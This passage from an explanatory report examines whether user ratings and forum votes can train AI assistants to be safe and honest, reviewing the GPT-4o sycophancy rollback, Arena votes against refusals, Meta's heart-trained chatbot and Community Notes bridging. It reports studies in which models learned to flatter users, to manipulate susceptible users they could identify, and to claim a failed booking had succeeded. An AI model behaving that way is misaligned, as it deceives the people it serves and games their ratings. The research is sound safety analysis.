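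A second collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, had a different problem. Its labels mark the safer of two replies, but the judge classed even the safer one as unsafe in 82.2% of the 43,452 pairs, so those pairs can't teach a model that it should have refused.

A fairly small number of clean pairs can greatly reduce harmful responses. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the preferred reply was safe and the rejected one wasn't, which left roughly 11,000 from both collections. They used these to train three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters that lacked working safety training. Averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses fell from about 85% to 23.5% with a standard training method. It fell to 9.9% when the researchers introduced the pairs gradually from easy to hard. The models still refused almost no harmless requests that resembled harmful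 ones.

Forum votes might contain as many useful pairs as that. If one in a thousand of the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs compared a safe answer with an unsafe one, there would be 15,000 such pairs, more than in the whole cleaned set. But these would be mixed in with a thousand times as many pairs about other things, and voters may not have preferred the safe answer. An audit like the one of HH-RLHF could estimate how many such pairs there are and how often the safe answer won.

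Kumar and colleagues measured how their assistants responded to harmful requests, whereas the safety results of Wang and colleagues cover only the scores that preference models gave to replies. Wang's team also trained an assistant with reinforcement learning, using a vote-trained preference model fine-tuned on their own preference data. This assistant scored 64.5 on code and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for an assistant trained without votes. But the tests covered mathematics, code, open questions, writing, following instructions and general chat, so they don't show whether the assistant was better at refusing harmful requests.

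## Deployed assistants: what users' own ratings reward

A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply to her own question, so in some ways she is a better judge than a bystander. She knows what she meant and whether the reply addressed it.

But she also wants what she asked for. The man who wants to read his former partner's messages benefits from a working method, not from a refusal. On a forum, bystanders could vote against the method, but in a private chat his rating is the only one, so nobody can check whether two people who usually disagree would both approve of the reply.

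Users often ask about things they don't know, so many can't tell whether a reply is right. Someone who asks about stopping her blood-pressure tablets might rate the answer years before she could find out that it was bad advice. Users' ratings could therefore teach an assistant to do ordinary tasks well, but also to flatter and to comply too readily.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday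 it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed memory, which lets the assistant use what it knows about a user, and added more recent training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the flattery by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

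For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. Shifting the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2 points, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

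OpenAI's explanation that ratings helped cause the flattery is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because only OpenAI has the data. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts and the first by a few days, is the more direct, saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The fuller account says only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the problem. Neither reports training the same model again without the new signal. The rollback can't isolate that signal's effect because it reversed all the changes together. The shorter account also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of OpenAI's training, so the April update may have changed how much they counted, not whether they did.

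The A/B test is better evidence against recipient ratings because, whatever caused the sycophancy, the people who used the model didn't mark it down enough to stop the launch. They may have liked other parts of the update. User feedback also seems to have helped end the episode, since it was among the things OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it recognised the problem.

### How much people prefer agreement

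If ratings teach flattery, people should prefer replies that agree with them, especially when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three collections of human comparisons. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, since agreeing with a valid claim, such as that Paris is in France, is appropriate. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and scored each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On two sets of test cases, it matched people's judgements of whether a reply agreed inappropriately about 92% and 93% of the time.

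None of the three collections consists of thumbs ratings from a deployed assistant. Arena comes closest, because its visitors ask their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote requests for the task and picked replies as if they needed the answers. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared four replies at a time. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

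| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. This counts against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere. But Arena's visitors prefer agreement most strongly on moral claims that the grader judged to be wrong (last row). A typical case might be a man who insists he had every right to read his wife's diary. Strangers on r/AmITheAsshole would probably tell him he was wrong. On Arena the preference also grows with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depends on the claim to 16.3 when a lot does, while in HH-RLHF it shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9.

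The 23.4 figure may rest on little more than 100 examples, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100. If it does, and about half the pairs are ties, the margin of error is around 13 points either way, which would still leave the preference above zero. Arena's voters and Community Alignment's annotators also differ in who they are, what they asked about and what the researchers told them to do, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the gap between the two datasets.

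Reinforcement learning can turn a weak preference in the data into a strong tendency in the assistant. Across all claims on Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%. Among the pairs that differed in agreeableness, this corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of ln(28.4 / 19.8), or 0.36. If the penalty for moving away from the starting point is weak (β = 5 in the earlier formula), reinforcement learning raises the odds of the more agreeable reply about sixfold. An assistant that initially gave two such replies equally often would end up giving the more agreeable one 86% of the time.

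Flattery can also come from sources other than people's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that de-emphasized those values. Across 14 existing models, putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Memory could therefore plausibly have contributed in the GPT-4o case too, and OpenAI says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

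### Votes against refusals

Agreement with a false claim mostly concerns honesty. For harmlessness, the relevant question is how users judge a refusal. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) answered it in *What's in My Human Feedback?* without setting out to study refusals, because their method detects any feature that separates the replies people choose from the ones they reject.

The method turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads some of the pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the replies differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks each description against 300 other pairs, and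 the researchers discard descriptions that fail. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

The features capture much of what people prefer. On average, their improvement over guessing was 67% as large as a trained reward model's. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down reasons for their preferences, which the method never used. About 60% of those reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

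Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found in three of them (PRISM asked people around the world to discuss values and controversial subjects with chatbots):

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
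| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |

Refusing had the largest effect of any feature on Arena. The researchers read the pairs in which the feature was strongest and found mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, often next to a reply that supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply, so they weren't just punishing needless refusals. The preference for sexual content stayed the same when the researchers left out every pair with an explicit refusal, so irritation at refusals doesn't explain that preference either.

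Anthropic gave its HH-RLHF crowdworkers a separate task in which they looked for harmful replies, while nobody asked Arena's visitors to think about harm, so the contrast between the two datasets doesn't show that the crowdworkers have better values. Arena also attracts people who want to test chatbots, some of whom ask for forbidden things to see what happens. The figures are correlations, so voters may have been reacting to something that tends to accompany refusals, such as a preachy tone. A reward model trained on the votes would still learn the correlation.

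Movva and colleagues then tried to correct Arena's votes. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the original data and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer the wrong reply fairly consistently. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other abilities the benchmark tests, including mathematics and following instructions.

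That is a large gain from changing 1,000 labels in a collection that began with roughly 240,000 comparisons. A developer can therefore remove much of the damage without discarding Arena's votes. But the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the experiment measured a reward model's scores, not how an assistant trained on them would behave. The correction also depended on the researchers, who decided that the refusals were right and the voters wrong.

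Votes matter even to developers who never train on them, because Arena uses them to publish a ranking of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the repaired labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against an equally rated opponent from 50% to about 66%. A company could have raised its model's place in the original ranking by making the model refuse less.

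### Confidence, length and admitted doubt

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, asked a similar question with a simpler method. They wrote a list of traits in advance, used a language model to label which reply in each pair showed more of each trait, and compared the labels with people's votes. Their measure, strength, multiplies the share of pairs that differ in a trait by the votes' agreement with the trait beyond chance, which ranges from −1 to 1.

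In 10,000 English conversations from Arena, collected in the summer of 2024, voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). Voters disliked an avoidant tone (−0.07), admissions of limits or uncertainty (−0.05) and refusals (−0.05).

The figure for refusals is much smaller than the 31 points that Movva and colleagues found, but the two are compatible because refusals on Arena are rare and usually lose. For example, if one pair in ten differs in whether the reply refuses, and the refusing reply wins a quarter of those pairs, the agreement beyond chance is 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5 and the strength is 0.1 × −0.5 = −0.05.

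The results for honesty are mixed. Encouragingly, voters favour replies that a language model rated as more accurate, though its ratings may have been influenced by some of the same things as the votes, such as detail and a confident tone. Voters also reward a confident tone and penalise the admissions of doubt that a calibrated assistant has to make.

In another dataset, where several kinds of people judged the same replies, experts favoured longer replies slightly less than non-experts did, with a strength of about 0.31 compared with 0.37. An AI judge favoured them slightly more than either group, so replacing users with a language model wouldn't remove this bias.

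In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, while an experimental version with a similar name competed for users' votes on Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had answered. The Arena version's replies were almost always longer and more enthusiastic, with more bold text. It also acknowledged its own limits slightly less often. This suggests that competing for votes can encourage these traits, though the comparison doesn't show why Meta built the Arena version that way.

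### Refusals in ordinary conversations

Arena's visitors see two replies side by side, so they can punish a refusal by choosing the other reply. Users in an ordinary chat can react only by writing back or leaving. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in what such users wrote, such as "great job" or a request to label the y-axis of a chart. Their data came from two public collections, LMSYS from Arena's site and WildChat from people who used GPT models for free in return for sharing their chats.

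In both collections, user messages that led to a praised reply were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen messages. The researchers read these messages and found that users tended to praise the model when it went along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many users were trying to talk the model out of its safety training and used praise to encourage it. A developer who rewarded every reply that got a "thank you" would therefore reward some replies that went along with improper requests.

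Yet the same study found little sign that users complain about refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the share was about the same whether the user went on to praise the reply, criticise it or do neither. Most criticism followed poor answers rather than refusals. The preference against refusals that dominates the Arena results may therefore account for a small part of users' ratings in everyday use.

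This is only partly reassuring, because in a sample of 1,000 replies, 2.5% is about 25 refusals, too few to reveal a modest difference. People who meet a refusal may also close the window without commenting. Even a small share of ratings can do harm if it is consistent. If 1 rating in 100 concerns a refusal and nearly all of those are negative, the other 99 contain no evidence about refusals to outweigh them.

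Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to imitate replies that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn criticism. With feedback from WildChat, a weak model called Mistral improved on both tests of general quality. The other, Vicuna, barely changed on the easier test and got worse on the harder one. Part of the difficulty was that the automatic feedback detector was often wrong about ordinary conversations. Neither test measured safety, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the praise for improper compliance did any harm.

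### Training an assistant on hearts

Meta has published the most direct test with real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers trained a model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained a chatbot using this model's score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety, which came from labels made for that purpose.

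They chose hearts over thumbs partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies to which a new user gave a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the heart model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts.

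But it learned to give valid refusals low scores. This was almost unavoidable, because its training data count every reply without a heart as a failure, and about 99.9% of replies get none. A correct refusal and a wrong answer both count as 0, while a cheerful reply to a harmful request has some chance of counting as 1. The researchers tried to filter out unsafe examples with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. They left the data mostly unchanged and relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias.

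They then compared three chatbots that differed only in the weight of the heart score, with at least a million prompts from users for each:

| | No hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

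Users were assigned to the chatbots at random, so the training caused the extra hearts. The 28% increase is from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, but that understates a 16% drop in safety.

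The chatbot learned to say "bye" more because people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to have one. With the high weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had shown no wish to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

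This failure is milder than flattery that encourages someone's delusions, and a reader can spot it. Some of the learned habits were good. For example, when a user said she was having a bad day, a high-scoring reply offered sources of support. But the chatbot couldn't learn what to refuse from the hearts. It had to learn that from expert annotators' labels, and the two signals often conflicted, since the researchers found that heart and safety scores were negatively correlated.

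### Users who are easy to mislead

A model's average behavior can hide how it treats a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams and colleagues, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users, and even when only 2% were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. In a booking task, some models learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, which earned a good rating before the user could find out.

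Training on user ratings can reward manipulation even when few users are susceptible to it, if the assistant can tell who they are. Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, and a manipulative one gets it from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others. If 2% of users are susceptible and the assistant manipulates everyone, its thumbs-up rate is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%, far below the 60% it would get by being honest. If it can tell from the conversation who is susceptible and manipulates only them, the rate is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%. Training will favour this, and a developer who watches the average rating will see it rise by 0.6 percentage points.

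Because Williams and colleagues built susceptibility into their simulated users, their experiment can't show how many real people are susceptible, or how often they reveal it in conversation. It does show that training on ratings can teach a model to find such people without anybody intending it. The researchers also found that adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

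### Complaints that developers need to hear

Defenders of user ratings can fairly answer that these studies concentrate on cases where users are wrong. Even while explaining its mistake, OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and most criticism in the chat logs did follow a poor answer.

Users are also well placed to notice over-refusal. A programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process and gets a lecture on violence knows that the assistant has misunderstood her, and the developer can't learn from a written policy how often this happens. The PRISM results suggest that people can judge such things with some care. Participants disliked chatbots that refused to take any position on a controversial topic, but they also disliked ones that asserted a definite opinion. They favoured a neutral tone, which is close to what many developers say they want.

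The programmer's thumbs-down looks the same in the record as that of the man who wanted his former partner's messages. A reward model could in principle learn from the requests to treat the two refusals differently, but only if people rated them differently, and both users have the same reason to be annoyed. Someone therefore has to read the conversations, which is feasible because refusals are rare. If 2.5% of 10,000 negative ratings concern refusals, a developer has 250 conversations to sort into mistaken and correct refusals, and can train on the sorted cases.

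Users who receive flattery or harmful help seldom complain, so reading complaints won't uncover these problems. Positive feedback may be more useful. In the LMSYS logs, when a user thanked the model for its reply to a toxic request, the model had often done something it shouldn't have. A developer could therefore search the positively rated conversations for toxic requests.

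## Experiments that correct natural signals

Movva and colleagues reversed Arena's votes against refusals. Doing that, or sorting users' complaints, requires someone who already knows which refusals were right. Researchers have also tried more general corrections: changing how ratings count, telling a model whose votes it is predicting, or turning the votes into written rules that people can edit. If one of these makes natural data usable for teaching harmlessness or honesty, it matters how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the person who designed the correction.

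### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes lets users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, add short notes to misleading posts. Contributors rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses these ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter developed the system. An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. An organised group could exploit this rule, and a note could also pass by pleasing only the larger political side.

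Twitter replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = general mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm receives no information about anyone's politics. It starts with provisional values for every rater and note, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between its predicted ratings and the real ones. Raters who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes raters with positive numbers and raters with negative numbers as two camps, and explains that X gives each rater only one such number to avoid fitting accidental patterns.

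If a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, their product is positive, so the model predicts a high rating regardless of the note's quality. The note's helpfulness is the part of its ratings that viewpoint, leniency and the overall mean don't explain, and only this part counts towards whether the note is shown. A note appears if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and gets the status "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

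Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Suppose also that the general mean is 0.3 and every rater has a leniency of zero. Everyone in the first group finds a partisan note helpful, and nobody in the second group does. Three quarters of each group find a plainer note helpful.

| Note | First camp | Second camp | Positive ratings | Viewpoint | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
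| Partisan | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Plainer | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For the partisan note, the first camp's ratings give 0.3 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1, and the second camp's give 0.3 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0. Adding the equations gives a helpfulness of 0.20. Only the plainer note appears, even though the partisan note has more positive ratings. If the first camp made up 90 of the 100 raters, the partisan note would pass the old 84% rule, but its helpfulness would still be 0.20.

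This calculation leaves out the algorithm's penalties on large values, which would shrink all these numbers somewhat. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives a penalty weight of 0.15 for leniency and helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoints. The difference between these weights matters most when only one camp has rated a note. If every rater has a viewpoint of +1 and approves, the note's helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to 0.7, and many combinations fit equally well. The exact fit with the smallest penalty puts 0.12 into helpfulness and 0.58 into viewpoint, so the note stays hidden until people in the other camp approve of it too.

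### How well Community Notes works

In survey experiments, Wojcik and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum considered the selected notes helpful, and that the notes improved readers' understanding of misleading tweets. Twitter users who saw the notes were also less likely to share the tweets. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, but X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how it scores notes. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the algorithm and matched 99.7% of the notes' actual statuses.

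That doesn't show whether the notes are true. Matthew Allen and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate. Accuracy may be lower on breaking news, where there is less published research to cite than there is on vaccines.

Coverage is much weaker. *Supernotes* (2024), by Soham De and colleagues, reports that no note won enough support to appear on 91% of the posts for which somebody had proposed one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, examined 283 misleading posts about American elections that had accurate notes. For 74% of these posts, X wasn't showing the notes to all users. Notes also tend to arrive late. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the feature widely, probably because notes appeared after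 most sharing had happened.

Delay hardly matters for training a preference model, since a developer can wait for the ratings. Low coverage matters more, because a hidden note may be either false or true but unwelcome to one camp, so a developer shouldn't automatically label it worse than a displayed one. Notes that reach −0.08 are safer negative examples, though both camps could still be wrong about them.

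De and colleagues used the ratings to steer a language model with best-of-N sampling. The model drafted many notes based on those that contributors had already proposed for a post, and a scorer trained on millions of ratings picked the draft most likely to appeal to people with different viewpoints. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen draft to the best existing note about 75% of the time.

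*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by Haiwen Li and colleagues, proposes going further by using the community's ratings to train the models that write notes. The researchers warn that polished but misleading notes could be rated highly if the notes raters find helpful aren't reliably accurate. Both projects concern notes on posts, so neither tests whether training on a bridging score would teach an assistant to refuse harmful requests.

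### Biases that both camps share

Bridging corrects only for bias that divides raters along the line the algorithm finds. Suppose 80% of each group would rate instructions for reading a former partner's messages as helpful. With an overall mean of 0.3, the instructions get a helpfulness score of 0.5 (0.8 minus 0.3) and pass easily. People on the political left and right can both want to spy on a former partner, who belongs to neither group of raters.

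The result would change if the main division were between people who want to monitor their partners and people who fear being monitored. The algorithm would then treat the instructions like the partisan note and keep them hidden. But the algorithm picks whichever division best explains the ratings, and on a political network that division is likely to be political. A developer could choose the opposed groups, as jury learning lets her choose the jurors, but then her choice would determine much of what counts as harm.

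Requiring broad agreement can also work against honesty. A true correction that embarrasses one side may never appear, and an assistant trained on these ratings might learn to leave such corrections out. For contested political claims, the method is probably still much better than counting votes, because a writer can't succeed by flattering only one side.

A developer also needs to know how each person rated many different texts. X publishes these ratings for Community Notes. Reddit publishes only vote totals, though the developer can still find out which community cast the votes.

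### Telling the model whose votes it is predicting

*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) put the subreddit's name in front of each question, so that the model could learn that r/Conservative and r/askliberal upvote different answers. This deals with part of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues described. The dataset has about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits, and a comment counted as better only if it was posted later than the other and had at least twice as many upvotes.

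They trained preference models on the votes, with and without the subreddit's name. They then trained assistants directly on the pairs and asked GPT-4 which of two assistants' answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 chose the first assistant's answer.

| Subject | Votes predicted without name | Votes predicted with name | Name beats no name | Wrong name beats right name |
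|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 57% | 48% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 56% | 44% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62% | 44% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 60% | 41% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55% | 46% |

Including the subreddit's name improved vote prediction by about one percentage point at most, partly because the question often reveals the community. Someone who asks how to retire at 35 is probably writing to a forum about early retirement. The assistants gained more from the name. They did worse when given the name of a random subreddit on the same subject instead, so they had learned something about particular communities.

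Human judges agreed with GPT-4 about 70% of the time. Across eight subreddits, the judges expected the community-aware answer to get more upvotes in 46.5% of cases and the ordinary answer in 37.1%; the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Few judges were daily users of the subreddit they assessed, and the judges agreed with each other only moderately.

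The people and models in this experiment judged which reply a given community would upvote, not which reply was right. If r/Conservative and r/askliberal prefer different answers about immigration, the model can predict both preferences accurately, but someone still has to decide which one an assistant should follow when a user doesn't name a community.

For harmful requests, this decision determines whether the model helps or refuses. In the earlier example of a refusal, a method and a joke, pooling all the communities' votes ranked the method first, although most communities preferred the refusal. A model that knows the community could recover each group's ranking, which is an improvement. But it would still help users of some forums spy on people, while refusing users of most others.

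Kumar, Park and colleagues recognise that such models could reinforce a community's stereotypes and ignore members who disagree with the majority. Reddit's vote totals also hide disagreements within a subreddit. The researchers suggest combining community preferences with balanced views and controls that people can understand, but didn't test this.

A developer could use the method without picking a community. They could ask the model how each of the 187 subreddits would judge a reply, then keep only the judgements that nearly all of them share. This would resemble bridging, with subreddits as the camps, and would have the same weakness, since many forums might agree on a harmful answer.

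### Turning preferences into written principles

A community's name doesn't explain why its members prefer one reply to another. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to express preferences as a short list of readable rules. The title refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge replies. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the rules come from the data, unlike the traits in *Feedback Forensics*, a later study by some of the same researchers.

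The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each preference pair and suggests rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite reply".
2. The researchers group similar rules, using numerical representations of their meaning.
3. They keep one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each rule to the pairs, voting for one reply or marking the rule as irrelevant.
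5. The researchers drop rules that don't help to predict the original choices and keep the best few, usually five.

The researchers test the list of rules by giving it to a language model and having the model predict the preferred reply in other pairs. The hardest test used human comparisons with every label reversed, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with rules that the method had extracted from 65 pairs. With the original labels, the list slightly reduced agreement, from 73% to 68%, because GPT-4o already shared most people's preferences and the five rules omitted some of them.

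Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They extracted separate lists of rules from 100 pairs of each kind and tested them on 1,000 more. Each list worked better than no list on its own kind of data but didn't seem to work on the other. All the harmlessness lists included rules against promoting illegal actions. The method can therefore recover a value from a small number of examples, but the crowdworkers who made the harmlessness comparisons had chosen replies with harm in mind, unlike visitors to Arena. The rules from Arena votes look quite different. One of them, "Select the response that presents a definitive stance without nuance", agreed with 57% of the votes to which it applied.

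Once a rule like that is written down, a developer can delete it, write a better one and relabel the data. Findeis and colleagues suggest this but leave testing it to future work. If the edited rules do make an assistant more honest, the votes will have helped the developer find the problem, but the improvement will come from her judgement that nuance is good, since the voters favoured the opposite.

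A developer might also never see the rules that matter most for harm. By default, the method discards any rule that applies to less than 10% of the pairs, and refusals were far rarer than that in the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied. In such data, a rule about refusals could predict users' choices perfectly and still be discarded at the last step. She can lower the limit, but she would then have to read many more rules that fit by chance.

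The surviving rules may not be the reasons people had for their choices, because very different lists can predict the same choices equally well. For example, voters who seem to prefer "overly lengthy" replies may have wanted more information. Findeis and colleagues also warn that the data may contain harmful biases even if the list contains no harmful rules.

### Letting people correct the model's inferences

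One way to find out what voters meant is to ask them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system that shows people what a model has inferred from their choices and lets them change it. A language model first suggests reasons for choosing each of many options, then condenses them into named dimensions. For moral dilemmas there are 10, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The system then finds a direction for each dimension in the numerical representation of the options, so that people can change the model by changing the words.

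The researchers ran one experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. Some did nothing else, while others also saw the three most relevant inferences after each choice and could either keep or remove each one, or change its strength on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how many percentage points each addition improved predictions of a participant's other choices by.

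| Addition | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows show gains in addition to those from the named dimensions, and the −0.7 could easily be due to chance. The named dimensions alone helped more than any edits. Edits mattered most when the model had data on only a few choices, which makes sense because many explanations still fit so few choices.

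In both experiments, people preferred the summaries that used their edits, even when removing inferences about films didn't improve predictions. A developer therefore can't rely on people's approval of a summary to show that it is accurate. For example, someone may endorse "you value honesty" because she would like it to be true.

These experiments measured success by how well the model predicted each participant's choices. Suppose the man who wants to read his former partner's messages sees the model's inference that he doesn't care about privacy. If it is true and he confirms it, the model will predict his choices better and be no less likely to help him read the messages. If he is ashamed of it and removes it, the model may predict his choices less accurately but become a better guide to how an assistant should behave, a change that would count as a failure by this measure.

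Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to replies from language models, though without participants. Fifteen dimensions, such as conciseness and clarity, captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with about 15% for ten dimensions in moral dilemmas and films. People would therefore be unable to edit much of what separates one reply from another. The method also works only if the person who gave the signal is available. A developer can ask a current user what she meant by a thumbs-down, but not the thousands of people who voted on a forum ten years ago.

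### Training on behaviour that researchers chose in advance

Developers can also start by deciding which traits they want, then create examples of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 study from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good reply. The researchers then replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with these conversations. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

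One test case resembles the question about blood-pressure tablets. A user says she is stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, this week, doesn't need a doctor, and would like some calm films to watch. The comparison model recommended films and told her to be gentle with herself. The model trained on the traits warned her that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged her to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose safely. It also suggested films in case she was already following a supervised plan. She might well have rated the comparison model's reply higher.

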